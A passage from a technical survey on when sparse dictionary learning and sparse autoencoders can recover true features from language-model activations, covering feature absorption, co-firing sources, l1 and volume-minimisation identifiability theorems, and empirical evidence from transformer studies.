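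They also prove that absorption lowers the ℓ1 penalty for orthogonal features of magnitude 1. As t rises from 0 to 1, reconstruction stays perfect and the penalty for a sample with both features falls from 2 to 2 − t. Part of this drop occurs because the child's atom gets longer, which allows a smaller code. If every atom must have length 1, the penalty is 1 − t + √(1 + t²), which still falls from 2 to 1.41.

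Their small experiments agree closely with the identity for nested features. When one of the four features (the child) fired only with another (the parent), the SAE learned the fully absorbed solution, t = 1. When the parent's magnitude varied around 1, absorption was partial. With both features at magnitude 1, the child's latent was 1.27 and the parent's was 0.22, matching the predicted √(1 + t²) and 1 − t for an atom of length 1 and t = 0.78. At a parent magnitude of 0.9, the parent's latent fell to 0.12, as predicted. At 0.75 it was zero, because the predicted value, 0.75 − 0.78, is negative and the SAE does not allow negative codes.

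With a fixed ratio, absorption also keeps the parent's and child's latents from co-firing, so the absorbed codes can have the singleton intersection property, which the true codes lack. Garfinkle and Hillar note that one can confirm that a proposed solution is unique by checking its dictionary and codes against their conditions. An absorbed dictionary could pass this check while the true one fails, so passing does not show that the atoms match the original features.

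*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for a different outcome, in which the parent's atom replaces those of its children. In its model, each child's atom is the sum of a shared parent direction of length 1 and an orthogonal direction of length b unique to that child. The parent's value therefore always equals the number of active children, so the children's atoms can represent the data without a separate atom for the parent.

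With m active children, coding each child takes m entries and leaves no error. Coding only the parent takes one entry and leaves a squared error of mb². If each entry costs λ, the parent alone is cheaper when

λ > b²m/(m − 1).

Below this threshold, using the children's atoms gives the lower loss, and each of these atoms contains the parent's direction, similar to what Chanin and colleagues call absorption. Above it, the children disappear from the dictionary. If only one child is active, no penalty is high enough to give the parent alone a lower loss. Zhang and colleagues compared the two losses on simulated samples and found the switch close to the predicted threshold in all 30 settings, which mainly confirms the algebra. Trained SAEs, a harder test, switched near the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

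### Sources that always co-fire

If two sources are always active together, any two linearly independent directions in the plane of their atoms fit the data as well as the true atoms do. Requiring non-negative codes does not resolve this, because moving the two directions further apart within the plane keeps every code non-negative. *Intersecting Faces* (2015) shows that in a finite dataset one can also move an atom slightly towards the other without making any code negative.

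When two sources are always active together, the plane spanned by their atoms can still be identifiable, even if the individual atoms are not. Suppose sources 1 and 2 always occur together, and the supports include {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4}. If the four atoms are linearly independent, the three-dimensional subspaces spanned by the atoms in each support intersect exactly in the plane spanned by a₁ and a₂.

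For any source i, let C(i) be the set of sources that belong to every support containing i. If Garfinkle and Hillar's other conditions hold, the data determine the span of the atoms in C(i), because this span is the intersection of the subspaces for the supports containing i. The supports alone do not determine the atom aᵢ any more precisely, since every other source in C(i) is a parent of i. Under the singleton intersection property, C(i) contains only i, so the span is a line. For a nested child, it is the plane spanned by the child's atom and its parent's. For sources that always co-fire, it is the subspace spanned by all their atoms.

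Eldar and Mishali also treat groups of sources as subspaces, but they assume that the groups are known. Finding the groups from the data requires more:

- The members of a group always co-fire, and for any two groups, each sometimes fires without the other. A group that fires only with another has the same ambiguity as a nested child.
- The values within a group vary in all of its dimensions. Two sources that always co-fire in a fixed ratio fill only a line, and the data cannot distinguish them from a single source.
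- The atoms in any two observed supports are linearly independent together, so that subspaces do not meet by accident.

With enough samples on each support, the smallest intersections of the observed subspaces are the groups, and the dimension of each group is the number of sources in it.

Two training runs could therefore return different atoms that span the same plane. Comparing the subspaces would reveal this match, but comparing the atoms one by one would not. Finding the atoms within the plane requires information beyond the supports. For example, if the two values are independent and non-Gaussian, ICA within the plane could separate them.

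### When exceptions are rare

Exact nesting may be less common than near-nesting, in which a child occasionally fires without its parent. If a fraction ε of samples contain such an exception, it takes 1/ε samples on average to see one, and about 3/ε samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Suppose a child fires on one token in 1,000, and its parent is absent in 1 per cent of those cases. Then ε is 10⁻⁵, or one exception per 100,000 tokens. Nelson and colleagues trained their language-model SAEs on 512 million tokens, which would contain about 5,000 such exceptions. Exceptions are easy to observe at this scale, but they may not change the learned dictionary.

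How much an exception helps depends on the criterion. To reproduce a sample containing only s_c a_c, a dictionary with the altered child atom must give the parent the value −t s_c, which takes an extra entry. A limit of k entries per sample rules this out only if the sample already has k active sources. If codes must be non-negative, one exception rules out every positive t. If the criterion is the total number of entries, a well-chosen t can save one entry elsewhere, which offsets the extra entry from one exception, so two exceptions are needed to favour the true dictionary.

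When the parent's and child's coefficients have a fixed ratio, recovery may fail even if the child often fires without its parent. Let η be the share of the child's firings in which the parent is absent, and suppose codes can be negative. Each time the child fires, the true dictionary uses 2 − η entries on average for the pair, and the absorbed dictionary uses 1 + η. The absorbed dictionary is therefore sparser whenever η is below one half.

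After absorption, an SAE with non-negative codes cannot exactly reproduce the exceptions, where the child feature fires without its parent, so training must balance this error against the saving in sparsity. Chanin and colleagues tested this with a child that fired without its parent 5 per cent of the time. When both features fired, the parent's latent was 0.67 instead of 1, which corresponds to t = 0.33. The exceptions had therefore reduced absorption by about two thirds.

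Recovery can fail even when the ratio of the parent's value to the child's is not exactly fixed. Suppose the atoms are orthogonal with length 1, and when both fire, the child has value 1 and the parent's value has mean ρ and variance v. Representing these samples with the single atom a_c + ρa_p adds an average squared error of at most v and uses one fewer nonzero entry. If the objective adds a penalty of λ for each nonzero entry, this lowers its average value whenever v is less than λ.

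Noise can also hide the exceptions. Suppose the parent's value is 1 when it fires, and the noise along its direction has a standard deviation of 0.5. If we treat the parent as absent whenever its measured value is below 0.5, we miss it in 16 per cent of the samples where it fires. If true exceptions make up 1 per cent of the child's firings, about 95 per cent of the apparent exceptions are false. With a standard deviation of 0.1, almost none are false.

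One response is to give the informative samples more weight. Bobin and colleagues do this for mixtures with no more sources than measurements, because samples with large values in several sources can make the sparsest solution wrong. Their algorithm gives a sample more weight when its estimated code is sparser, so samples dominated by one source count for more. This relies on the estimated codes being roughly right. In an absorbed dictionary with a fixed ratio, a sample with both parent and child has one active entry for the pair, while a sample with the child but not the parent needs two. Weights based on those codes would therefore favour the samples that caused the absorption.

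## Recovery by minimising the ℓ1 norm and the volume of the dictionary

The number of nonzero entries in the codes is a poor objective for an algorithm. Finding the sparsest code for a single sample is already NP-hard, and a little noise in the data leaves few exact zeros to count. Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, therefore study the ℓ1 norm of the codes:

minimise Σ |s_jn| over A and S, subject to X = AS and atoms of length 1.

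Without the length constraint, making the atoms longer and the codes smaller would lower the sum without limit.

Unlike ℓ1 minimisation with a known dictionary, this problem is not convex. Reordering the atoms and flipping their signs gives 2ᴷK! equally good solutions, and a search may also stop at a dictionary that matches none of them.

The true dictionary is a local minimum if no small change to it lowers the ℓ1 norm, and a search that starts close enough can then find it. It is the global minimum if no other dictionary has a lower ℓ1 norm. If it is only a local minimum, a wrong dictionary may have a lower ℓ1 norm, and a more thorough search would then give a worse result.

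### When the true dictionary is a local minimum

Suppose first that K = d. A small change to the dictionary adds small multiples of the other sources' values to each code entry. This moves the entry for source i away from zero in samples where the source is zero, which raises the ℓ1 norm, but may grow or shrink the entry in samples where the source is nonzero. The true dictionary is a local minimum if, for every small change, the increase in the ℓ1 norm from the zero entries exceeds any decrease from the nonzero ones.

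Wang, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning*, turn this comparison into an exact condition for unlimited data. For each pair of different sources, let

b_ij = E[s_j sign(s_i)] − (a_i · a_j) E|s_j|.

The condition is that, for all numbers e_ij with i ≠ j that are not all zero,

Σ b_ij e_ij < Σ_i E[ |Σ_j e_ij s_j| ; s_i = 0 ],

where the expectation on the right includes only samples in which source i is silent. The true dictionary is then a sharp local minimum, which means that the ℓ1 norm rises at least in proportion to the distance from it, as |x| does around zero and x² does not.

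The first term of b_ij measures how the sources' values vary together, and it is zero when the sources are independent with mean zero. The second measures the overlap between the sources' atoms, and it is zero when the atoms are orthogonal.

The right-hand side must also be positive for every choice of e_ij. If the active sources' values have a joint density, this holds exactly when, for any two sources, each is sometimes active without the other. This is again the singleton intersection property, so a nested child violates the positivity condition too.

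Earlier results cover random supports with independent Gaussian values, which leaves only the overlaps between atoms to control. Gribonval and Schnass assume that each source is nonzero independently with probability p. They require that, for each atom, the vector of its inner products with all the other atoms has length below 1 − p. The true dictionary is then a local minimum with high probability, given on the order of K log K samples.

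Wu and Yu (2018), in *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning*, found a condition for local identifiability that is sufficient and, except exactly at the boundary, necessary. A simpler condition, which is only sufficient, requires that for each atom, the vector of its k largest inner products with the other atoms have length below (K − k)/(K − 1).

The difference matters for 768 random atoms in 768 dimensions with k = 40. The vector of one atom's inner products with all the others has a length of about 1, which exceeds Gribonval and Schnass's limit of 0.948. The vector of the 40 largest has a length of about 0.54, well below Wu and Yu's limit of 0.949.

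If every pair of atoms has the same cosine similarity μ, the exact boundary is √k·μ = (K − k)/(K − 1). The number of active sources can therefore grow in proportion to 1/μ², whereas the coherence guarantee for a known dictionary allows only about 1/(2μ). However, the coherence guarantee covers every sparse code and Wu and Yu's result concerns random ones, so the two are not directly comparable.

*On the Local Correctness of ℓ1-minimization for Dictionary Learning* (Geng, Wang and Wright, 2011) proved the first local result for overcomplete dictionaries. It again assumes random supports and independent, zero-mean Gaussian values of equal variance. The number of active sources, k, must be below both a constant divided by the coherence and a constant fraction of K. The number of samples must grow faster than K³k, which is about 2.7 trillion for K = 4,096 and k = 40, before any constant factor.

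Their experiments needed far less data. With 5K ln K samples, a local search recovered dictionaries with d = 0.6K if the codes were sparse enough, and it went from succeeding to failing quite abruptly as k grew. For K = 4,096, the same formula gives about 170,000 samples, although that dictionary would have more than five atoms per dimension, compared with fewer than two in the experiment.

### Non-negative sources

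Wang and colleagues also allow the true codes to be non-negative, in which case co-firing makes the sources' values vary together. If the atoms a₁ and a₂ are orthonormal, replacing a₂ with a₂ + t·a₁ for a small positive t changes the atom's length only by an amount of order t². The replacement lowers source 1's entry by t·s₂ whenever both sources fire, and creates a new entry of size t·s₂ whenever source 2 fires alone.

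The ℓ1 norm therefore falls if more than half of source 2's total activity occurs while source 1 is also active. The true dictionary is a sharp local minimum only if more than half of each source's total activity occurs while the other is inactive. Otherwise the search moves towards an absorbed atom, even though neither source is nested in the other and their values need not have a fixed ratio.

Overlap between the atoms can partly compensate for co-firing. If the two atoms have cosine similarity μ, the limit on the share of activity that coincides rises from ½ to (1 + μ)/2. With 40 of 768 sources active at random and non-negative Gaussian values, Wang and colleagues' condition allows any common cosine from 0 up to 1. With mean-zero values, the common cosine must be below 0.15.

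These results allow the learned codes to take either sign even when the true codes are non-negative. As with the exceptions to nesting, requiring non-negative learned codes would rule out the absorbed atom in an exact fit. With that constraint, if K = d and each source sometimes fires alone, the true dictionary is the global minimum, however often the sources co-fire. Each true atom must be a non-negative combination of the atoms of any other dictionary that fits exactly, and since all atoms have length 1, the weights add up to at least 1. Non-negative weights cannot cancel when several sources are active, so no sample has a code with a smaller ℓ1 norm than its true code.

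### The co-firing pair under the ℓ1 norm

The earlier example of a co-firing pair shows how far a local minimum can be from a global one. Each of the two sources fires with probability p, both fire together with probability q, and their values when firing are randomly ±1. ICA stopped recovering the pair's orthonormal atoms once q/p exceeded 1/3.

Suppose that we rotate the atoms by an angle θ between 0 and 45 degrees. A sample with one active source then has outputs of size cos θ and sin θ. A sample with both active has outputs of size cos θ + sin θ and cos θ − sin θ, which add up to 2 cos θ. The expected ℓ1 norm is therefore

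L(θ) = 2(p − q)(cos θ + sin θ) + 2q cos θ.

This equals 2p for the true atoms and 2√2·p − √2·q at 45 degrees. The true atoms have the lower norm if

q/p < 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586.

L is concave between the two angles, so its minimum is at one end. Non-orthogonal pairs of atoms do not give a lower value. For two atoms at any angles, the objective is a sum of one term per atom, divided by the sine of the angle between them. Each term is smallest at 0 or 45 degrees, or at a right angle to one of these, and the sine is largest when the atoms are orthogonal.

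The expected number of nonzero entries is 2p for the true atoms and 4p − 3q for the rotated pair, so counting gives the true atoms while q/p is below 2/3. For p = 0.05, the expected values per sample are:

| q/p | ℓ1 norm, true atoms | ℓ1 norm, rotated | Nonzeros, true atoms | Nonzeros, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (independent) | 0.100 | 0.138 | 0.100 | 0.193 |
| 0.40 | 0.100 | 0.113 | 0.100 | 0.140 |
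| 0.60 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| 0.80 | 0.100 | 0.085 | 0.100 | 0.080 |

The slope of L at θ = 0 is 2(p − q), which is positive when q < p. This covers only rotations, but tilting one atom at a time gives the same limit. With random signs, the increases and decreases in the ℓ1 norm from the co-firing samples cancel, leaving only the increase from the other samples. The true dictionary is therefore a local ℓ1 minimum unless the sources always co-fire. If the nonzero values are always +1 instead, the rule for non-negative sources applies and the limit is q/p = 1/2.

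So between 0.586 and 1, a search that starts near the true atoms finds them, but a search for the lowest ℓ1 norm returns their sum and difference. The rotated pair is also a local minimum for any positive q, so a search from a bad starting point can return the wrong atoms even when the sources are independent.

The equal magnitudes cause the global failure. If the values are independent Gaussians whenever both sources fire, the samples with both sources active spread evenly in all directions and add the same amount to the objective at every angle. The samples with one active source then determine where the minimum lies, and the true atoms are the global minimum for every q below p.

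Wang and colleagues give a counterexample with continuous values. Two sources are each active independently with probability 0.67, so q/p is also 0.67. When both are active, their values have a correlation of 0.98 or −0.98 with equal probability, which makes their magnitudes nearly equal. The true dictionary is a sharp local minimum, but the expected ℓ1 norm of the pair at 45 degrees is about 1.5 per cent lower.

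Sharpness can still distinguish the two. Wang and colleagues prove that if the true dictionary is a sharp local minimum, it is the only sharp local minimum, up to order and sign. They assume that a weighted sum of active sources is never exactly zero, which holds when the values have a joint density given the support. The supports may be dependent. The co-firing example violates the assumption about weighted sums because its magnitudes are equal, and the rotated pair is also a sharp local minimum in that example.

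Wang and colleagues also propose a numerical test for sharpness, based on the fact that a small perturbation of the objective does not move a sharp minimum. One could run this test on the output of each search and keep a dictionary that passes, instead of the one with the lowest ℓ1 norm.

### Minimising the volume

The ℓ1 conditions for unit atoms depend on how much the atoms overlap. Hu and Huang, in *Global Identifiability of ℓ1-based Dictionary Learning via Matrix Volume Optimization*, remove this dependence for K = d by solving a different problem:

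minimise |det A|, subject to X = AS and Σ_n |s_jn| ≤ 1 for every source j.

The determinant is the volume of the box whose edges are the atoms. Limiting each source's total activity stops the atoms from shrinking to zero. Hu and Huang arrive at this problem by starting from the ordinary ℓ1 problem. They rewrite it as minimising a weighted sum of the atoms' lengths, then replace the sum with a product and the product with the determinant.

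Their guarantee uses a geometric condition on the true codes, called sufficient scattering. If each source is scaled so that its absolute values add up to 1 over the dataset, then all weighted sums of the N codes, with weights between −1 and 1, form a convex body inside the cube [−1, 1]ᴷ. The condition requires this body to contain the unit ball, and the ball to touch the body's boundary only at the centres of the cube's faces.

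Poe, Tadipatri and colleagues (2026), in *BLISS*, state the same condition as an inequality. For every vector v,

Σ_n |v · s_n| ≥ ‖v‖,

with equality only if v has at most one nonzero entry. A mixture of the scaled sources must therefore have more total activity than a single source with a weight of the same length. Poe and colleagues extend the theorem to systems that evolve over time and receive unknown sparse inputs.

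Any other solution has codes WS and dictionary AW⁻¹ for some invertible matrix W. The volume of this dictionary is |det A|/|det W|. Each row w of W must satisfy Σ_n |w · s_n| ≤ 1, so the inequality above gives ‖w‖ ≤ 1. The determinant of W is at most the product of the lengths of its rows, so |det W| ≤ 1 and the other dictionary's volume is at least that of A. The volumes can be equal only if every row has length 1. Each row then has a single nonzero entry of ±1, so W only reorders the sources and flips their signs.

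The theorem requires A to be invertible but places no limit on the overlap between atoms. It also does not require independent sources, because the condition concerns one fixed set of codes and involves no probability distribution.

For the co-firing pair with random signs, the volume criterion has the same limit as the ℓ1 norm, q/p = 0.586, but this limit applies to any two linearly independent atoms. If the sources take only the values 0 and 1, the criterion finds the atoms up to q/p = 1/2. The scattering condition already fails at q/p = 0.29, so it is sufficient but not necessary.

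The limit of one half applies more generally. Suppose the sources are non-negative and more than half of source i's activity comes while source j is active. Subtracting a small multiple of source i from source j then lowers source j's total activity. Scaling that total back up to 1 shrinks the dictionary's volume, so the true dictionary is not the minimum. This condition always holds when source i is a nested child of source j.

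The scattering condition also shows why the sources must be sparse. For the body to reach the centre of face j, the weights must equal the sign of source j wherever that source is active, and the weighted sum of every other source must be zero. Only the weights in samples where source j is silent can be adjusted to make these K − 1 sums zero, so there must generally be at least K − 1 such samples.

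Checking the condition for given codes is NP-hard in general, so Hu and Huang analyse random ones. If each source fires independently with probability p and has standard Gaussian values, they bound the probability of failure by

4 exp(K ln K − N p(1 − p)).

For K = 768 and p = 40/768, this bound becomes small at about 103,000 samples. This is only a rough guide, because the bound cannot hold with its constants exactly as stated. For two sources with p = 0.9 and 200 samples, it puts the failure probability below one in a million, but a direct calculation shows that the probability is at least about one in four.

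Sun and Huang's *Improved Identifiability and Sample Complexity Analysis of Complete Dictionary Learning* extends the result to any independent values whose tails fall at least exponentially, but does not specify the constant. Both sample bounds require the sources to fire independently. Dependent sources can satisfy the scattering condition, but these bounds do not show how many samples such sources need.

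### Volume with more atoms than dimensions

When K exceeds d, A is not square and has no determinant, so Sun and Huang (2025), in *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization*, measure its volume through det(AAᵀ). Let r_j be the total absolute value of source j over all samples. Their problem is equivalent to

minimise ½ ln det(AAᵀ) + √d · √(r₁² + … + r_K²), subject to X = AS.

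The second term equals the largest value of Σ w_j r_j over weights w_j whose squares add up to d. At the minimum, the squares of the r_j also add up to d.

The scattering condition has to be stronger here, so a larger set replaces the unit ball. This set consists of all vectors produced by taking a K-by-d matrix with orthonormal columns, scaling each nonzero row to length 1, and multiplying the result by a unit vector in d dimensions.

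When K = d = 3, the set is the unit ball, which touches each face of the cube at its centre. With three atoms in two dimensions (K = 3, d = 2), the set is larger and touches each face along a circle of radius 1, the largest that fits in the face. The body built from the codes must contain this larger set.

Sun and Huang's proof then follows the same plan as for K = d:

- The rival's codes have the form WS + B, where the rows of B are orthogonal to those of S. The true dictionary A equals the rival dictionary times W.
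- Let Q have columns that span the row space of A. Scattering makes each source's total activity under the rival at least the length of the corresponding row of WQ.
- The squares of these totals add up to d, so the squared entries of WQ add up to at most d.
- By the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means, the determinant of (WQ)ᵀWQ is then at most 1, and the rival's volume is at least that of A.

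As in the case K = d, the deterministic condition does not assume independence. As published, however, it rules out any two sources being active in the same sample. The circles pass through the midpoints of the cube's edges, including (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). To reach (1, 1, 0), the weights must match the sign of source 1 wherever source 1 is active, and the sign of source 2 wherever source 2 is active. To reach (1, −1, 0), they must still match the sign of source 1 but have the opposite sign to source 2. These requirements conflict if the two sources are ever active in the same sample.

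The larger set contains the corresponding points for every pair of sources whenever K exceeds d. The condition therefore allows only one active source per sample, and clustering the samples by direction already solves that case.

A weaker condition may be enough, since the proof uses only the matrix Q that belongs to the true dictionary. But the proof has another gap. The rival must fit the data, so its dictionary times B must be zero, but Sun and Huang omit this constraint when they argue that B cannot change a source's total activity.

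Their sample bound assumes that every set of k sources is equally likely to be active and that the values are independent Gaussians. It limits the probability that the scattering condition fails to

4 exp( (K/2) ln(K²/d) − N k²d/K³ ).

In the running example, the first term is about 20,460. Each sample reduces the exponent by 0.000018, so the bound is uninformative until N reaches about 1.14 billion.

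Sun and Huang say the required number of samples is of order (K²/d) ln(K²/d), which is only about 218,000 in this example. But the formula in their theorem also contains the factor K²/(2k²), which is about 5,200 here. That factor is constant only if the share of active sources, k/K, stays fixed as K grows.

When k is at least 2, some sources are active at the same time and the published scattering condition fails. The theorem therefore would not apply even with a billion samples, and the bound cannot be correct for any large N. The last step of the bound's proof also replaces a factor in the exponent with a larger one, which makes the bound smaller than the preceding line justifies.

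The criterion itself may still work. Sun and Huang tested it on random problems with 20 atoms in ten dimensions, k = 5 and 200 samples. An algorithm that alternates between updating A and S recovered the dictionary with a total squared error of about 10⁻⁸ in repeated runs. It succeeded even though sources were active at the same time, which suggests that a correct theorem with a weaker condition may exist, at least for random supports.

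### Polynomial-time algorithms

Both the ℓ1 and the volume problems are non-convex, so knowing that the minimum is unique does not give a way to find it. Some algorithms provably recover the dictionary in polynomial time, but the proofs require stronger assumptions about the codes.

For K = d, Spielman, Wang and Wright's method in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* solves a series of linear programs. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, the guarantee covers sources with Gaussian values that fire independently, with at most on the order of √K active at once (√K is about 28 for K = 768). It therefore does not cover sources that fire together more often than they would if independent. Sun, Qu and Wright later raised the limit on active sources to a constant fraction of K.

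Arora, Ge and Moitra's algorithm handles overcomplete dictionaries. It groups the samples into overlapping clusters, then estimates the atoms by averaging or by a procedure similar to K-SVD.

A simple average shows why co-firing is a problem for such a method. If two sources take the values 0 and 1, each is active with probability p, and both are active with probability q, then the average of all samples in which source 1 is active is a₁ + (q/p)a₂. For orthonormal atoms and p = 0.05, the angle between this average and a₁ is about 3 degrees if the sources are independent and about 22 degrees if q/p = 0.4. If the sources have random signs, multiplying each sample by the sign of source 1 makes the second term average out.

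Barak, Kelner and Steurer use a hierarchy of semidefinite programs, which are convex problems over matrices. Their algorithm works with codes that are less sparse, but requires several conditions on the moments of the sources. Wang and colleagues note that non-negative codes do not satisfy these conditions.

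## How transformer activations compare with the conditions

For the theorems to apply to a transformer, its activations would have to be linear sums of features, with few active at once. The dictionary would have to be well conditioned, the supports varied, the magnitudes free to vary, the noise small and the number of atoms known. An engineer who separates recorded voices can check such assumptions against the original recordings, but nobody knows a language model's true features, so the same check isn't possible.

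### Measuring features that nobody has observed

Researchers usually use an SAE's latents as proxies for the features and measure how often they fire together. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses two measures of whether latents i and j appear in the same documents. Conditional occurrence is the larger of P(i | j) and P(j | i). Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) is the logarithm of P(i, j)/(P(i)P(j)), scaled to run from −1 for latents that never co-occur to 1 for latents that always do. More pairs had high conditional occurrence than high NPMI, a pattern nested pairs would produce.

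The argument is circular if the SAE has already distorted the features. Suppose a parent feature fires on 5 per cent of tokens and its child fires on 0.1 per cent, always with the parent and in a fixed ratio. Computed over tokens, the true conditional occurrence is 1 and the true NPMI is 0.43. After full absorption, the parent's latent never fires when the child's does, so the measured values are 0 and −1, and a perfectly nested pair looks mutually exclusive.

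An SAE can also mix correlated features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that this happens when an SAE has too few active latents, because mixing improves reconstruction, and they find that most commonly used SAEs have too few. Low correlation between latents is therefore weak evidence that the features are independent. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, add that finding a recognisable meaning for a latent is no evidence that an identifiability theorem's assumptions hold.

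Some evidence does not depend on an SAE. Text statistics show which words and topics occur together, regardless of how the network processes them. Labelled examples give supervised directions for chosen concepts. Small networks trained on known features show how training arranges those features.

However, supervised directions have their own bias. A difference of means, like the simple average in the previous section, includes part of any atom that co-fires with the target. If two orthonormal atoms have 0-or-1 sources that fire equally often and have correlation φ, the differences between the active and inactive means are a₁ + φa₂ and a₂ + φa₁. The cosine similarity of these two directions is 2φ/(1 + φ²), or 0.55 for φ = 0.3, although the atoms are orthogonal. A probe fitted by regression corrects for the correlation, but it estimates the best direction for reading a feature, which differs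 from the atom when the atoms are not orthogonal.

### Linear sums and the unexplained remainder

SAEs reconstruct much of the variance in activations as a sparse linear sum, which supports the model x = As, but they always leave some error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran about 247,000 activations through existing SAEs and fitted linear maps from the activations to the SAEs' errors. The maps predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, which suggests that the SAEs had failed to learn some directions entirely.

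The rest of the error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of the Gemma models as the SAEs grew, for a fixed number of active latents. SAEs trained on this part alone reconstructed it poorly and learned features that were less interpretable. Engels and colleagues call it nonlinear error, meaning only that no linear map predicts it from x. It would therefore also include any random noise and any mistakes the encoder makes in choosing the code. Leaving it out worsened the model's predictions in proportion to its size, which would be surprising if it were noise that the network does not use.

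The condition on noise is therefore hard to judge. In the running example, Garfinkle and Hillar's guarantee of proportional error covers deviations up to about 0.0014 per cent of a sample's length. To meet that limit, an SAE's squared error would have to be no more than about two parts in ten billion of the sample's squared length. The noise around the true dictionary could be much smaller than an SAE's error, but these experiments can't separate the two.

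Terms in a linear sum can also need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a multidimensional feature irreducible if it does not split into parts that are independent or never co-occur. They clustered the atoms of SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and reconstructed activations from one cluster at a time. Some of these reconstructions formed circles, such as one with the months of the year in order. Moving a model's hidden state along such a circle changed the model's answers to modular addition problems as predicted.

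The two coordinates of a circular feature are nearly always active together, so their supports can identify only the plane the circle lies in. According to Shi and colleagues, it is not yet known how common such features are.

### Features that fire on a large share of tokens

Most SAE latents fire rarely, but training forces them to, so their rarity is weak evidence about the features. Latents that fire often despite this training are more informative. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10 per cent of tokens, and report that SAEs have many that fire on 10 to 50 per cent. In one SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, they found 21 dense latents that promote or suppress next tokens with a particular first letter. These were a fifth of the dense latents, so there were about 105 in total. Since each fires on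 more than 10 per cent of tokens, together they add more than ten active entries to the average token.

To find out whether training creates dense latents regardless of the data, they removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the layer's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. If training did create them, dense latents should have reappeared in other directions, but the new SAE had almost none. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, and dense latents appeared as before. Both results held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

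This is good evidence that the activations contain a dense subspace, but not that the individual latents match true features. As Sun and colleagues point out, latents that fire together this often may span the true dense features without aligning with them. Sun and colleagues were able to explain fewer than half of the dense latents. Of those, some tracked position in a sentence or text, some tracked part of speech, and one pair tracked the model's uncertainty about the next token.

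Dense latents also tend to come in antipodal pairs. For each pair of latents, the team multiplied the cosine similarity of their encoder weights by the cosine similarity of their atoms, then scored each latent by its largest product with any other. Most latents that fired on more than 30 per cent of tokens scored above 0.9, because another latent pointed in nearly the opposite direction. SAE codes cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent one source that takes both signs. If both latents in a pair fire on more than 30 per cent of tokens but never together, their source is nonzero on more than 60 per cent of tokens.

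If a source is nonzero on every token, every other atom can be determined only up to adding a multiple of that source's atom. Removing the dense subspace first and then looking for sparse features in the rest, as in the retraining test, would recover each remaining atom except for its component in the dense subspace.

The number of active features may also change over the course of a text. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations, roughly the number of directions in which they vary locally, without using an SAE. The estimate rose steadily with position in the text in two language models, but stayed nearly constant in an artificial signal with stable statistics. Exactly k-sparse samples fill k dimensions around a typical point, so the rise suggests that later tokens have more active features. This inference is uncertain because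 noise and curvature also affect such estimates.

### Whether related features point in similar directions

Conditioning depends on the angles between atoms, and the clearest evidence on what determines those angles comes from a small network with known features. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words such as "the". Each sample covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and its code s has a 1 for each word that occurs in them and a 0 for the rest. This gives K = 10,000 sources with the dependencies of real text, and about 1.62 million training samples.

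An autoencoder compresses each code to x = As, with d mostly between 200 and 1,000, and reconstructs source i as

ŝᵢ = max(0, ‖aᵢ‖² sᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (aᵢ · aⱼ) sⱼ + bᵢ),

where bᵢ is a learned bias. The sum over j is the interference from other active words. If the sources are independent, interference is noise, and the network does best with nearly orthogonal atoms and a negative bias that cuts off what remains. But "December" often occurs with "Christmas", so a positive inner product between their atoms lets each word help to reconstruct the other.

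Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in training language models, strengthens this tendency. Representing every word separately requires atoms of length about 1, so the squared weights sum to about 10,000. Projecting the codes onto their d leading principal components requires squared weights that sum to only d.

The trained networks used interference in this way. "Beatles" was almost impossible to reconstruct when it was the only active word, but in 81 per cent of the validation samples that contained it, the other words improved its reconstruction. The atoms for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order in their two leading principal components, as the months' co-occurrence statistics do. No two of these atoms were orthogonal. With d = 200, words with related meanings formed clear clusters. At d = 800, the clusters weakened without weight decay, but adding weight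 decay restored them.

Not every word followed this pattern. In a network with d = 800, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, using R² = 0.5 as the threshold. Another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder to reach that threshold. The remaining 5,405 words were in neither group.

Related features end up aligned when the network is short of dimensions or trained with weight decay. This raises coherence between features that often fire together, and both the coherence and the co-firing make them hard to separate. For atoms of length 1, a single pair with a cosine similarity above 0.414 rules out the RIP guarantee for ℓ1 minimisation at every k.

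Closely aligned atoms can still be linearly independent, however. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, which would be impossible if their atoms lay in a plane, unless the months' occurrences were nearly two-dimensional. The twelve atoms presumably span many more dimensions, and the circle shows the two most prominent. For two non-negative sources, overlap between atoms can even help slightly, because it raises the share of coinciding activity that the ℓ1 norm tolerates. The clusters come from two-dimensional maps that don't preserve angles, so they don't show how much coherence rises.

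Prieto and colleagues found the same clusters and the circle of months in a two-layer transformer. They had trained it to output every word that had appeared so far, a task that rewards storing words and is quite different from predicting the next token.

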